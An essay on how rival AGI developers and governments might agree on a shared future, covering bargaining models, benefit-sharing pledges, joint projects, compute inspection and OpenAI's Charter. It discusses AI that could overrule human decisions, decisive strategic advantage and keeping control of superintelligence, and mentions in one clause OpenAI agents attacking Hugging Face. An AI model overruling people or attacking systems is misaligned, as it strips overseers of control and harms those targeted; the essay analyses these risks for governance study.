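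Yudkowsky's proposal addresses political control. He wants humankind to stay in charge of its destiny, and he expects direct voting to take over as people become wise enough for it. Until then, the AI could overrule a decision if it predicted that people would regret it. Yudkowsky would not let a politician overrule someone on those grounds. He says that among humans, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Someone who wants elected people to have the final say might reasonably hold AI to the same standard. A developer in second place would also have to trust the winner to install the agreed procedure rather than its own preferences.

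### Room for many societies

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) proposes letting people live in different utopias. In its "framework for utopia", people form communities around their own ideals, and anyone may leave. The central authority, if there is one, only keeps the peace between communities and protects the right to leave. One community could then ban AI from government while another obeyed a superintelligence.

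Eric Mack explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* that Nozick's framework is a way to discover good societies. People differ too much for anyone to design the right society for all of them, but they can try several, leave the bad ones and copy the good ones. Nozick compared utopian planners to cavemen sitting down to work out the best possible society for all time.

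Under the framework, socialists, monks and libertarians could each pursue their ideals, provided that they don't force anyone to join them. But some ideals attract few volunteers. Nozick noted that only about 6% of Israeli adults in the 1970s had chosen to live in a kibbutz, and he suspected that socialists are tempted to impose their vision because they sense how few would volunteer. Similarly, a developer with an unpopular vision would attract few people under the framework, so it has more to gain from winning outright.

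Nozick called people who would force everyone into one kind of community "imperialistic utopians", and admitted that his framework could not satisfy them. The hardest problem is who will restrain them. Mack replies that the other communities would learn to cooperate in their own defence, as well as learning how they want to live. That may be reasonable to hope while no community is much stronger than the rest. After AGI, a single imperialist with a decisive strategic advantage could defeat all the others before they learned to cooperate. The defenders would need an AI at least as capable as the imperialist's, and they would have to decide whether people control it. The framework lets each community decide whether people control the AI within its own borders, but the communities would still have to agree on who controls the AI that defends them all.

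*The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), on the blog Thousand Nations, favours the framework but points out that real communities also affect their neighbours, so someone has to judge disputes, and that leaving has to become much easier. A community building an unsafe superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who had moved away to avoid it. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* raises the possibility that parents in isolated communities will mistreat their children, and a small child can hardly use a right to leave.

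### Goods that help whatever people want

Under MacAskill's viatopia proposal, people would postpone choosing a final society and agree on useful things such as abundance, knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe. Some readers of his essay doubted that this required anything new. One suggested that markets might already be the best route to viatopia. In this reader's view, governments would tax harmful side effects, prevent any single superintelligence from dominating, and let a good future emerge without anyone designing it.

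Another reader replied that economic theory supports a weaker claim. The first theorem of welfare economics implies that markets without failures reach an efficient outcome, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world with one very rich person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. The second theorem implies that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, but only after the right transfers of wealth, which may be enormous. The first reader agreed that redistribution was important. Markets could therefore help rivals produce more after AGI, but the rivals would still have to agree on who owns what at the start.

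In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader objected to MacAskill's use of "we". The reader wrote that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, and that even the more enlightened can't agree on anything significant, so hoping for a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another asked how AI companies and the people affected by their products would agree before irreversible changes began. A third found it concerning that most visions come from the heads of the leading labs.

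One of these commenters proposed viatopia "all the way down", a society that never accepts a final answer about how to live. Keeping options open is less neutral than it sounds. People who already feel sure how everyone should live lose something each year the decision is postponed, and if it is postponed forever, they never get the society they want. MacAskill's list also implies a position on political control. A permanent handover to AI would close off other futures, so a viatopia should presumably avoid one until people have had time to think. This gives developers guidance, but it would not appeal to someone who wants the handover soon.

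Charbel Raphael, another commenter, likes viatopia as a shared culture but thinks shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. He cites the UN Charter as proof that countries can align without becoming uniform. But its first signatories had just been on the same side in a world war, so the example supports his point about history better than the hope that common values can be designed in advance.

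### Agree on what to do

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how people with incompatible values manage to share a legal system. He observed that when judges disagree about an abstract principle, they move to something more specific. They agree on the result and a modest explanation for it, without settling the deeper reasons.

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, uses the protection of endangered species to show that people can support the same law for different reasons. Some think they have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. Agreement on an abstract principle often works less well. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but they still disagree about abortion. Legislators have sometimes created regulatory agencies by agreeing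 that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what those words mean.

Describing an action in detail can help people agree, even though describing an ideal society in detail divides them.

Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those worried about much more advanced AI. They recommended such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and practical action is urgent. For example, both groups could support limits on military AI, the first to protect civilians now and the second to reduce later dangers.

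The method could also work for rival developers, though Stix and Maas did not write about them. For example, developers could agree on a rule that no AI system may command armed forces. One might support it because it thinks people should always govern. Another might expect AI to do this better than people eventually, but not trust any existing model to do so. A third might fear its competitors' models. They could all follow the rule without sharing a vision of society after AGI.

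But rivals who agree only on actions would miss out on the lower enmity that comes with a shared vision. In the race model's first two-team example, halving the teams' enmity was enough to make both take full precautions. Teams that promised the same precautions but kept their full enmity would still be tempted to cheat, so such rivals also need inspections or penalties.

Stix and Maas also warn that these agreements can be brittle, because the parties haven't examined when their reasons will stop supporting the same policy. In the example, the second developer would support the ban on AI commanders only until it had a model it trusted. It might abandon the rule just as the first developer came to think it essential. Stix and Maas consider such an agreement a stopgap, and worry that settling quickly on one policy could end a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy.

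They still worry that a careless agreement might end up as a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They contrast this with a certification scheme that requires specific safety tests. They think the vague principle would hide disagreements without producing any action. AI companies at a summit could easily make this mistake while believing they had found common ground.

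### What publics and governments want

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes one of the more useful attempts to find out what people want after AI takes over most work. The Project and Windfall Trust surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries and let them vote on each other's reasons.

| Question | Most common answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| If AI handles most tasks, which society would you prefer? | Guaranteed jobs with shorter hours: 52% | Guaranteed income: 39% |
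| What should your community get if AI automates many jobs? | Free public services: 57% | Direct cash: 10% |
| How should a global AI fund deliver its resources? | Cash sent straight to people: 67% | Government grants or better public services: 9% |
| Why should people share AI's benefits? | AI is built on shared human knowledge: 46% | To compensate for lost jobs: 32% |
| Would AI make better decisions than elected governments about AI's impact on your life? | Agree: 38% | Disagree: 28% |

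People across regions and income levels preferred jobs, although the preference was weak in North America. They disagreed far more about the reasons. Agreement that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption was 75% among participants in Indonesia and 10% among Buddhist participants. This fits Sunstein's view that people agree on a policy more easily than on its justification.

The answers about services and cash are harder to reconcile. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, since 56% distrust their government to do what is right. If so, people agreed on the goods they want but not on who should deliver them. There was also no majority answer on whether AI should make decisions in place of elected governments.

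The survey's participants came from an online panel and needed reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35. According to the project, the survey is not nationally representative, so its results can't establish what the population of Indonesia or any other country wants.

Anthropic reached many more people when it used its Claude model to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025, according to AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*. IP Carrier's *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026) reports that about a third of the visions users described involved having more time, money or mental space. About a quarter were about better, more fulfilling work, and a fifth were about learning, healing or personal growth. Smaller shares were about creating something or fixing the world.

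These wishes are easy to combine, because one person's free time seldom stops another from learning Spanish. But they are mostly wishes for a better life within society, and they don't specify how society should work. The interviews also left out everyone who avoids Claude, including people who dislike AI altogether.

Fears may overlap in much the same way. A multi-country poll by the research company Public First, reported by GZERO Media (2026), found that loss of human control over advanced AI was among people's most common concerns, along with unemployment and misuse. It also found a growing gap between countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* likewise shows attitudes changing very differently across countries, with several of the biggest increases in Indonesia and declines in trust and excitement elsewhere.

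Governments appear to agree more than their rivalry suggests. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports an analysis of 1,041 policy documents issued over a decade by nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The bodies had similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, help for workers, data protection and the use of AI in healthcare. Turbov and his colleagues had expected geopolitical competition to split them into camps.

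The bodies disagree about methods, including how to make AI transparent. APEC, a group of Pacific economies, relies on human officials who keep final authority over decisions. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, requires that citizens be told when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures, and the G20 relies on common principles that each country applies in its own way. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because he thinks each lets people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. He concludes that countries can cooperate without adopting the same rules.

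He may be too generous here. Telling someone that AI rejected their loan doesn't give them a way to overturn the rejection, and only APEC's approach, as he describes it, puts human authority first. His claim that the bodies converged independently also looks doubtful, because many countries belong to several of them and Turbov notes that the G20 had endorsed the OECD's 2019 AI principles by 2024. Copying principles still helps countries cooperate, but it is weaker evidence than independent agreement that different societies want the same things. Most of the shared priorities also concern AI as governments already encounter it, and agreement on accountability for algorithms can hide a disagreement about who should rule after AGI.

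### Would developers agree too?

Agreement among the public is weak evidence of agreement among developers. The people building AI chose to do so and, unlike survey participants, stand to gain wealth and power from it. Stanford HAI reports that AI experts and the American public have very different views of AI's future. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* claims a "clear disconnect" between what the public wants and the stated mission of the leading AI companies. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, so it has a stake in that conclusion, but people who spend their careers building superintelligence are plausibly keener on it than most.

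If voters in several countries want human control and public services paid for by AI, their governments could still impose similar conditions on companies that would never have agreed among themselves. This would work better in democracies than in China, and it would depend on voters caring enough about AI to change how they vote.

Voters might also want their own country to win the AI race. In a Pew Research Center survey, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. An American and someone in Shanghai could both want free healthcare from AI and still support a race between their countries to provide it.

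## Should the agreement come before AGI or after it?

The main reason to seek agreement before AGI exists is that the winner of the race may still be unknown. Two voters who each want their own country to win might then accept a rule that makes the winner share. After the race, the winner would get nothing in return for accepting the same rule. But people will know far more about AGI once they have it, and they may regret an earlier agreement that they can't undo.

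### Insurance against losing

The economist James Buchanan thought that uncertainty makes fair rules easier to accept. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* explains the argument that he and Geoffrey Brennan made in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People usually know which policy benefits them, but they are less sure how the rules for future policies will affect them, so they can agree on more when choosing rules. Buchanan wanted rules that everyone could accept, but whether uncertainty is enough to produce them remains an open question.

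Economists call this a "veil of uncertainty". John Rawls asked people to imagine that they did not know their place in society, but Buchanan relied on things that people really don't know. His standard example, according to Econlib, was accident law. People know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly everybody could agree on who should pay.

Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), which focuses on natural resources and the environment. Nick Bostrom applied it to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he favoured an early commitment to develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity.

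Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100. Both dislike risk, so each values an amount of money at its square root. At even odds, competing is worth half of √100, or 5, to each firm, the same as 25 for certain. An even split gives each of them 50, so both gain. If one firm's chance of winning then rises to 90%, competing is worth 9 to it, the same as 81 for certain, and it will refuse an even split.

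| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other firm would accept | Would both accept 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | Yes, barely |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | No |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | No |

The firms can still make a deal when the leader has a 90% chance of winning, since the leader would accept 85 and the other firm would gladly accept 15. But an even split is no longer possible once the leader's chance passes about 71%. The limits are the same for firms that don't mind risk but want to avoid the cost of racing. In the contest model, a firm with a 90% chance wins 90 on average and spends 9 on the race, which leaves it with 81.

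The firms' beliefs about their odds matter more than the true odds. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, each demands at least 56 of the 100, so no division satisfies both. Overconfidence prevents a deal here, though it could help rivals accept Yudkowsky's proposal, because each side could expect wiser people to come round to its values. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models have tied scores, which ought to make both companies unsure of winning, but the people who run AI companies may be more confident than that.

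Bryan Caplan, another economist, doubts that this kind of uncertainty explains many real constitutions. In *Magna Carta Club*, he says that it may apply to some rules, but that most rules permanently lock in existing advantages. Some rules about AI would do the same. A limit on who may build the largest data centres would favour the firms that already own them, and everyone at the negotiations would know it. A rule that whoever builds AGI first must give away half the gains is closer to accident law, at least while several firms have a realistic chance of getting there first.

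### Choices that are hard to undo

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) adds that waiting could let somebody else make the choice. Superintelligence might give its owner control of the world, and the board of the project that built it would then decide what happened next. The board could hand power back, but nobody could force it to. AI systems could also enforce laws indefinitely, so a bad law might never lapse or lose its supporters.

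Some parties would lose their leverage by waiting. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host parts of the chip supply chain that AI developers can't quickly replace. MacAskill expects this to give them substantial bargaining power in the early stages of an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. Later, the leader may be able to do without them.

He also worries about who will own resources in space, which vastly exceed those on Earth. Since 2015, American law has let companies own what they extract from asteroids. He expects that, by default, whoever grabs such resources first will keep them, and he thinks officials may have only a few years between realising that large-scale space settlement is coming and seeing it happen. But someone drafting a space treaty today could perhaps add, without much resistance, a clause making claims beyond the solar system depend on international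 agreement.

One advantage of acting early is that such a clause would be easy to add, because few officials expect it to matter. But a government that signed because it thought the clause was irrelevant might abandon it after winning the race to AGI, once whole star systems were at stake.

### What people could learn by waiting

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that nobody knows enough to design a whole society in advance. He said planners who change everything at once can't tell which change caused which result, so they can't learn from their mistakes. He also thought people have no scientific way to settle disagreements about the ideal society, so a government committed to one blueprint ends up suppressing those who want another.

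MacAskill, who also rejects utopian blueprints, thinks that committing to a particular vision today "would be a great mistake." This is a strong objection to agreeing on how everyone should live after AGI, but a weaker one to agreeing on how to divide the gains, because people could spend their shares on different ways of life.

Popper's piecemeal engineering relies on correcting mistakes, so it works only if society survives them. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that trial and error doesn't work for existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Developers can safely experiment with ways of paying people an income from AI, but they may get only one attempt at keeping control of a superintelligence.

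In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist gave a simpler reason to wait. He thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the dangers of AI, because people would know more later and could use their resources for other things until then. This argument was more persuasive in 2019 than in late 2026, when some people expected AI to be training its own successors within a year.

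AI might provide better advice after AGI, but MacAskill warns that an AI adviser could merely promote its user's narrow interests, depending on how its developer built it. He doubts that companies will build AI that is uncertain about morality and tries to find out what is good, because they will want their models to give predictable answers and avoid controversy. Rivals who postpone an agreement until AI can advise them may therefore have to rely on the winner's AI, and a losing government would have good reason to doubt that the settlement it recommends is fair. The rivals could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on which systems to consult and who may inspect them.

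*The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that people aren't ready to build powerful AI. They lack a workable theory of morality, are bad at long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. Fixing these flaws could take a long time and might not succeed. If the paper is right, much of the learning has to happen before AGI.

An early plan might also lead people to stop thinking too soon. Duvenaud feared that even a workshop could cause complacency, and a signed treaty would give officials a much better excuse for it.

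### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity thinks much harder about what it wants before making irreversible choices. In Ord's version, humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects, and only then tries to achieve its full potential. Suggested lengths for the reflection range from centuries to a million years.

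In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill said the long reflection could help people with very different values coordinate by giving them a common goal. Since civilisation may last billions of years, he compared spending tens of thousands of them on reflection to a person thinking for a few minutes about which career to choose. AI could supply arguments, but people would make the judgments, at least at first. He thought that telling AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do".

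Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, thinks a long reflection would require a world government. Ord hopes to need only enough binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson replies that many small choices can add up, within decades, to changes that nobody could realistically reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would have to interfere in people's lives far more than it would to prevent nuclear war. Hanson also argues that people would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection took a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever, and the agreement would become the kind of permanent choice it was meant to prevent.

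Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly expects that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from pursuing their own short-term interests. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* suggests that restricting physical progress could also make people less rational and less able to make moral progress. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* worries that societies without strong competition drift into worse habits of reasoning, though another participant sees little evidence that such decline is often permanent.

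Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. AI developers could agree to put off a few decisions, such as claims on other star systems, while letting the rest of society change. That would be a much smaller project than the long reflection, and most of his criticism wouldn't apply to it.

Even a short delay does little for a rival that expects to have no say when it ends. In a related passage that MichaelA includes, Lukas Gloor says that if careful, open-minded people end up in control, the world has already avoided most of the bad outcomes. He is more worried about the cases where they don't. A company in second place would therefore want a promise that it could take part in the decision as well as a promise that the winner would think before acting.

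### Bargaining over forever

A permanent agreement may be especially hard to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that the longer an agreement will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms. He accepted the usual view that agreements are easier to enforce when states expect to keep dealing with each other, but states must first decide which agreement to enforce.

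His model has two states and two possible treaties. Both states prefer either treaty to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each waits for the other to give in. In one example, a state gets 1 a year from the treaty it prefers, 0 from the other treaty, and −5 for each year without a treaty.

Let r be the rate at which states discount the future. Getting the better treaty forever is worth an extra 1/r today, and holding out costs 5 a year. The two balance when each side has a chance of about 5r of giving in each year. Since either side can end the standoff, the average delay is 1/(10r) years:

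- At a discount rate of 10%, the better treaty is worth an extra 10, and the average delay is one year.
- At a discount rate of 1%, it is worth an extra 100, and the average delay is ten years.

In the second case, the states lose an average of 50 each while they argue over 1 a year. The model also has outcomes with shorter delays, where one side may give way immediately.

Fearon's rough evidence is that border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would have to last indefinitely, often drag on for years, while governments usually agree fairly quickly to stabilise a currency for a limited time. He also cites a 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, who argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American official who expects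 chip controls to keep China behind could make the same argument about AI.

The model's result depends heavily on its assumption that only two treaties are possible. When states can offer compromises, the theory gives no clear answer, and in some models they agree at once. Companies can divide money in any proportion, so they may find a compromise faster than governments arguing over whether AI should ever rule. With more than two parties, a holdout also risks exclusion. In the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to exclude Britain by creating their own free trade area.

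In Fearon's model, states know which treaty is better for them, but parties behind Buchanan's veil don't. A longer agreement might make it even harder for parties to tell. Vermeule (2001) points out in the Yale Law Journal that if a decision matters for long enough, people may not know whether it will favour their own descendants. On this reasoning, rivals should find it easier to agree on a permanent rule that binds whoever wins than on one that gives a named government a permanent veto. But if today's leaders could use AGI to keep themselves or their values in power indefinitely, they would have a good idea of who would benefit from the rules centuries later.

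Quick agreement isn't always a good sign either. When states don't believe they could enforce any deal, Fearon expects them to avoid bargaining or to sign something vague for political reasons. Rival developers might agree easily on a vision of shared abundance because none of them expects to have to act on it.

### Agreements that expire

In a letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill similarly proposes that major new laws and institutions after AGI should lapse unless people renew them. He considers this most useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space. It could also apply to the governance of an international AGI project.

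Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. According to MacAskill, other countries were more willing to join the American-led project because the first terms were temporary.

By Fearon's logic, states should settle a short agreement sooner because they have less to gain by holding out. But MacAskill acknowledges that the parties could spend huge resources competing for influence whenever the agreement came up for renewal. Extending Fearon's example gives some idea of how the two effects compare. Suppose the states discount the future at 1%, each treaty lasts five years, and cooperation stops until they agree on the next one. The better treaty is then worth an extra 4.9 instead of 100, so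 the average delay falls from ten years to about six months, but it recurs each time a treaty expires.

| | Permanent treaty | Five-year treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay before cooperation starts | 10 years | 6 months |
| Average time without a treaty in the first 50 years | About 10 years | About 4½ years |
| Average time without a treaty in the first 200 years | About 10 years | About 18 years |

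The temporary treaties lose more in the end, but they start protecting people much sooner. That early protection could matter a lot for AGI if most of the danger comes in the first few years. However, a temporary treaty could go badly wrong if it expired during an intelligence explosion, when six months without rules might decide who controlled the technology.

Negotiators could avoid such gaps by keeping the old terms in force until they agreed on new ones. But the side that liked the old terms could then refuse every change, which would make the treaty permanent in practice. Both sides would foresee this and bargain as hard over the first treaty as they would over a permanent one. An expiry date helps only if the parties believe it will hold. In 1967, negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks settled just before the American executive's authority from Congress to make a deal ran out.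 Two rounds later, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass.

Choosing the expiry date would be difficult too, since AI could bring many years' worth of change in one year. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of after a set time. The law's duration would then adjust to the pace of change, but a developer that disliked the law could end it sooner by running more computers, adding another reason to race.

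The most serious problem is that an agreement on sharing the gains loses its value as insurance if it expires too soon. Suppose two firms with even odds agree to split a prize equally, but the agreement ends before either builds AGI. If one firm then has a 90% chance of winning, it will demand at least 81 in the next agreement, and the other will have lost its protection when it needs it. A sharing rule has to outlast the race, so rivals have good reason to settle it permanently while the winner is still uncertain. They could make temporary rules for AI rights and space, where they have more to learn.

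The rules for governing an AGI project don't fit easily into either group. People will probably want to change them as they learn how the project works. But if the rules lapsed after the project had built superintelligence, whoever ran it might be able to set the next terms alone, including those for the shares everyone else thought were permanent.

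## What would make a promise to share the benefits believable?

Even a sharing rule that never expires could fail once one party wins the race, because the winner will have less to fear from breaking its word and the losers will have less to bargain with. Rivals can foresee this while they are still competing, so they discount the promise and keep racing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but nobody could make one of them honour it later.

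*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses the problem to explain why states sometimes fight when a settlement would leave them both better off. One of its cases is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. The two could agree on terms that suit them both, so the rival's growth alone doesn't explain the attack. The declining state attacks because the rising state can't commit now to not demanding more when it is stronger.

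Suppose two equally strong states have a combined wealth of 10 and expect AGI to add 1,000. Both know which state will get AGI first, and that this first state would then win a war 90% of the time. War costs each side 20, and the winner takes everything. The second state can expect 0.5 × 1,010 − 20 = 485 from fighting now. If it waits, it can count on at most the 10 that exists today plus the 0.1 × 1,000 − 20 = 80 it could expect from fighting later. The first state would gladly promise it 500 to avoid a war, but would have no reason to pay more than 80 after getting AGI.

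Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts of power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival along the way, but in this example it has only 10 to hand over before the shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Companies can't go to war, but they can respond to the same problem by racing harder.

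Now suppose two developers each promise to pass on 45 out of a prize of 100 if they win. A rival who believes this with probability 0.3, and expects nothing from a winner who breaks the promise, values it at 0.3 × 45 = 13.5. How hard each developer races also depends on whether it means to keep its own promise. In the contest model, where effort is a quarter of the gap between winning and losing, the results are:

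| Situation | Winning is worth | Losing is worth | Effort per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Both intend to cheat, and believe each other at 0.3 | 100 | 13.5 | 21.6 |
| Both intend to pay, and believe each other at 0.3 | 55 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| Both intend to pay, and fully believe each other | 55 | 45 | 2.5 |

Two honest developers who distrust each other race about four times as hard as two who trust each other. If the prize was only 10 before someone described a grander future, each developer was putting in 2.5, so they will now race harder than before unless they fully believe each other's promises to share.

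### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, defined as profits that no firm could earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms caused by the AI that earned it. The pledge would be a legal contract, and the amount owed would rise with the firm's profits as a share of world output. In an illustrative schedule, the firm owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a firm with profits of $2 trillion owes $9 billion at the 1% rate and $200 billion at the 20% rate, which together are about a tenth of its profits.

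Firms would sign before any of them had a serious chance of earning so much, because the promise would cost them little then. A firm with a 1-in-1,000 chance of making $2 trillion a year gives up an expected $209 million a year by signing. If its chance is 1 in 10, it gives up $21 billion. It may already be late for some firms to sign. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its value had settled at about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

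*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Firms that sign compete for a smaller prize, but how much risk they take also depends on how much they value the good causes. In the earlier example, two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities faced a 50% risk of disaster. If the winner must give away half its gains, and both teams value the donated half as much as money they keep, the risk falls to zero. If they consider the donated half worthless, the risk stays at 50%, because the pledge makes winning less attractive but also gives the winner less to lose in a disaster. Giving away only a tenth lowers the risk to about 44% at best.

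A firm could avoid paying by spending its income on more chips, so it never reports much profit. A court could probably stop an ordinary company from doing this, but might not be able to stop one with a decisive strategic advantage. The clause also does little for a rival government that fears domination, since a donation to medical research wouldn't protect it.

### Paying before anyone wins

A developer that already owns part of its rival doesn't have to rely on a promise of future donations. Suppose two companies each own 20% of the other, and the winner ends up worth 100 and the loser nothing. The winner's owners keep 80 and the loser's owners get 20. The gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to 60, and effort falls from 25 to 15. Shares are ordinary property, which courts routinely protect, and investors can already own stakes in competing AI companies.

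However, a minority shareholder usually can't force a company to pay dividends, and the company may issue new shares that shrink the shareholder's stake. Competition authorities might also object to leading AI companies owning each other. Ownership is least reliable between hostile states. Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, so the Chinese government would be unwise to treat shares in American AI companies as secure.

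Payments that begin before AGI avoid some of these problems because nobody can take back money that the recipient has already spent. If a payer cheats by missing an instalment, the others also find out while they still have time to respond. But a company with revenues in the tens of billions can't prepay 45% of an economy that doesn't exist yet, so most of the payment would still be due after the winner had gained its power.

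### Joint projects and benefit-sharing schemes

If rivals build AGI together, none of them has to trust a separate winner to share the benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty to create a consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI and would distribute the benefits equitably among member states. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. They think frontier development may be easier to keep safe and secure in one international institution than in many separate projects.

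A partner with its own staff inside the project has a good chance of noticing any plan to keep the benefits from others. But the country hosting the computers could seize them. The project could spread them across several countries so that none had enough to continue alone, though this would be somewhat less efficient. Partners could also learn what they needed and leave. Under the MAGIC proposal, preventing misuse may require selective participation, with security checks on researchers. Stricter checks would make theft harder, but could leave some members without staff inside the project to watch over their share.

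Other schemes would leave development where it is and share the results. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy AI systems and supply them to people the industry neglects. The paper also argues that this could ease competition between states, but calls that argument more speculative.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) says that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade states behind the frontier to join a treaty. It also cites a suggestion in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) that leading states might favor sharing because it could increase their global market share. That makes the promise more believable, since the leader profits by keeping it. This incentive would disappear if AGI let the leader prosper without foreign customers.

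Recipients are safer if they can withhold something in return. Sastry and colleagues point out that many international agreements are deals, and that the Nagoya Protocol on biodiversity can be read, crudely, as payment for genetic resources. Countries without AGI could offer to stay out of the race or accept inspections.

A promise is also easier to believe when the benefit is hard to take back. A company can cut off a country's access to an online model within hours. Chips and copies of models are much harder to take back, but the recipient could use them to build dangerous systems or join the AI race.

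### Checking who is training what

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published three years before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, and thought that tracking computing and energy use could do much to make such controls workable.

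Sastry and colleagues explain why computing power is a good thing to track. Data centres are harder to hide than algorithms, and the most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count and which come from a very concentrated supply chain.

Counting chips can show that nobody is secretly training a much larger model, but not what the winner will do with its profits. It mainly gives the other parties time to respond. If a secret project needs six months and inspectors find it after two, the other parties have four months left. If AI has sped up research so much that the project needs only six weeks, inspectors who take two months will find it after it has finished. Young (2025) also warns in *Who's Driving* that a laboratory could train a compact model below the detection threshold and then scale it up rapidly. An inspection agency would therefore have to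 lower its thresholds as algorithms improved, which would bring more ordinary companies under inspection.

### What happened to OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's 2018 Charter went further than a promise to share. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI made this commitment because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions."

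OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and only OpenAI could decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI to qualify. By late 2026, an outsider could have argued that Anthropic qualified, but Anthropic had no way to hold OpenAI to the clause.

The clause is missing from OpenAI's newer principles, published on 26 April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), an omission Euronews (2026) noticed. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding, but he doesn't promise to stop competing. He gives general reasons for revising the principles, saying that the future is unpredictable, that OpenAI has to update its positions as it learns, and that it is a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago. He promises to be transparent about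 when, how and why the principles change, but doesn't mention the old clause.

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work, but the Charter was still on its website. It isn't clear whether the old commitment still applies, so a rival deciding how fast to go could hardly rely on it.

According to Euronews, Altman has also written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. If he is right about AGI's effect on people, promises made before anyone has it are less reliable.

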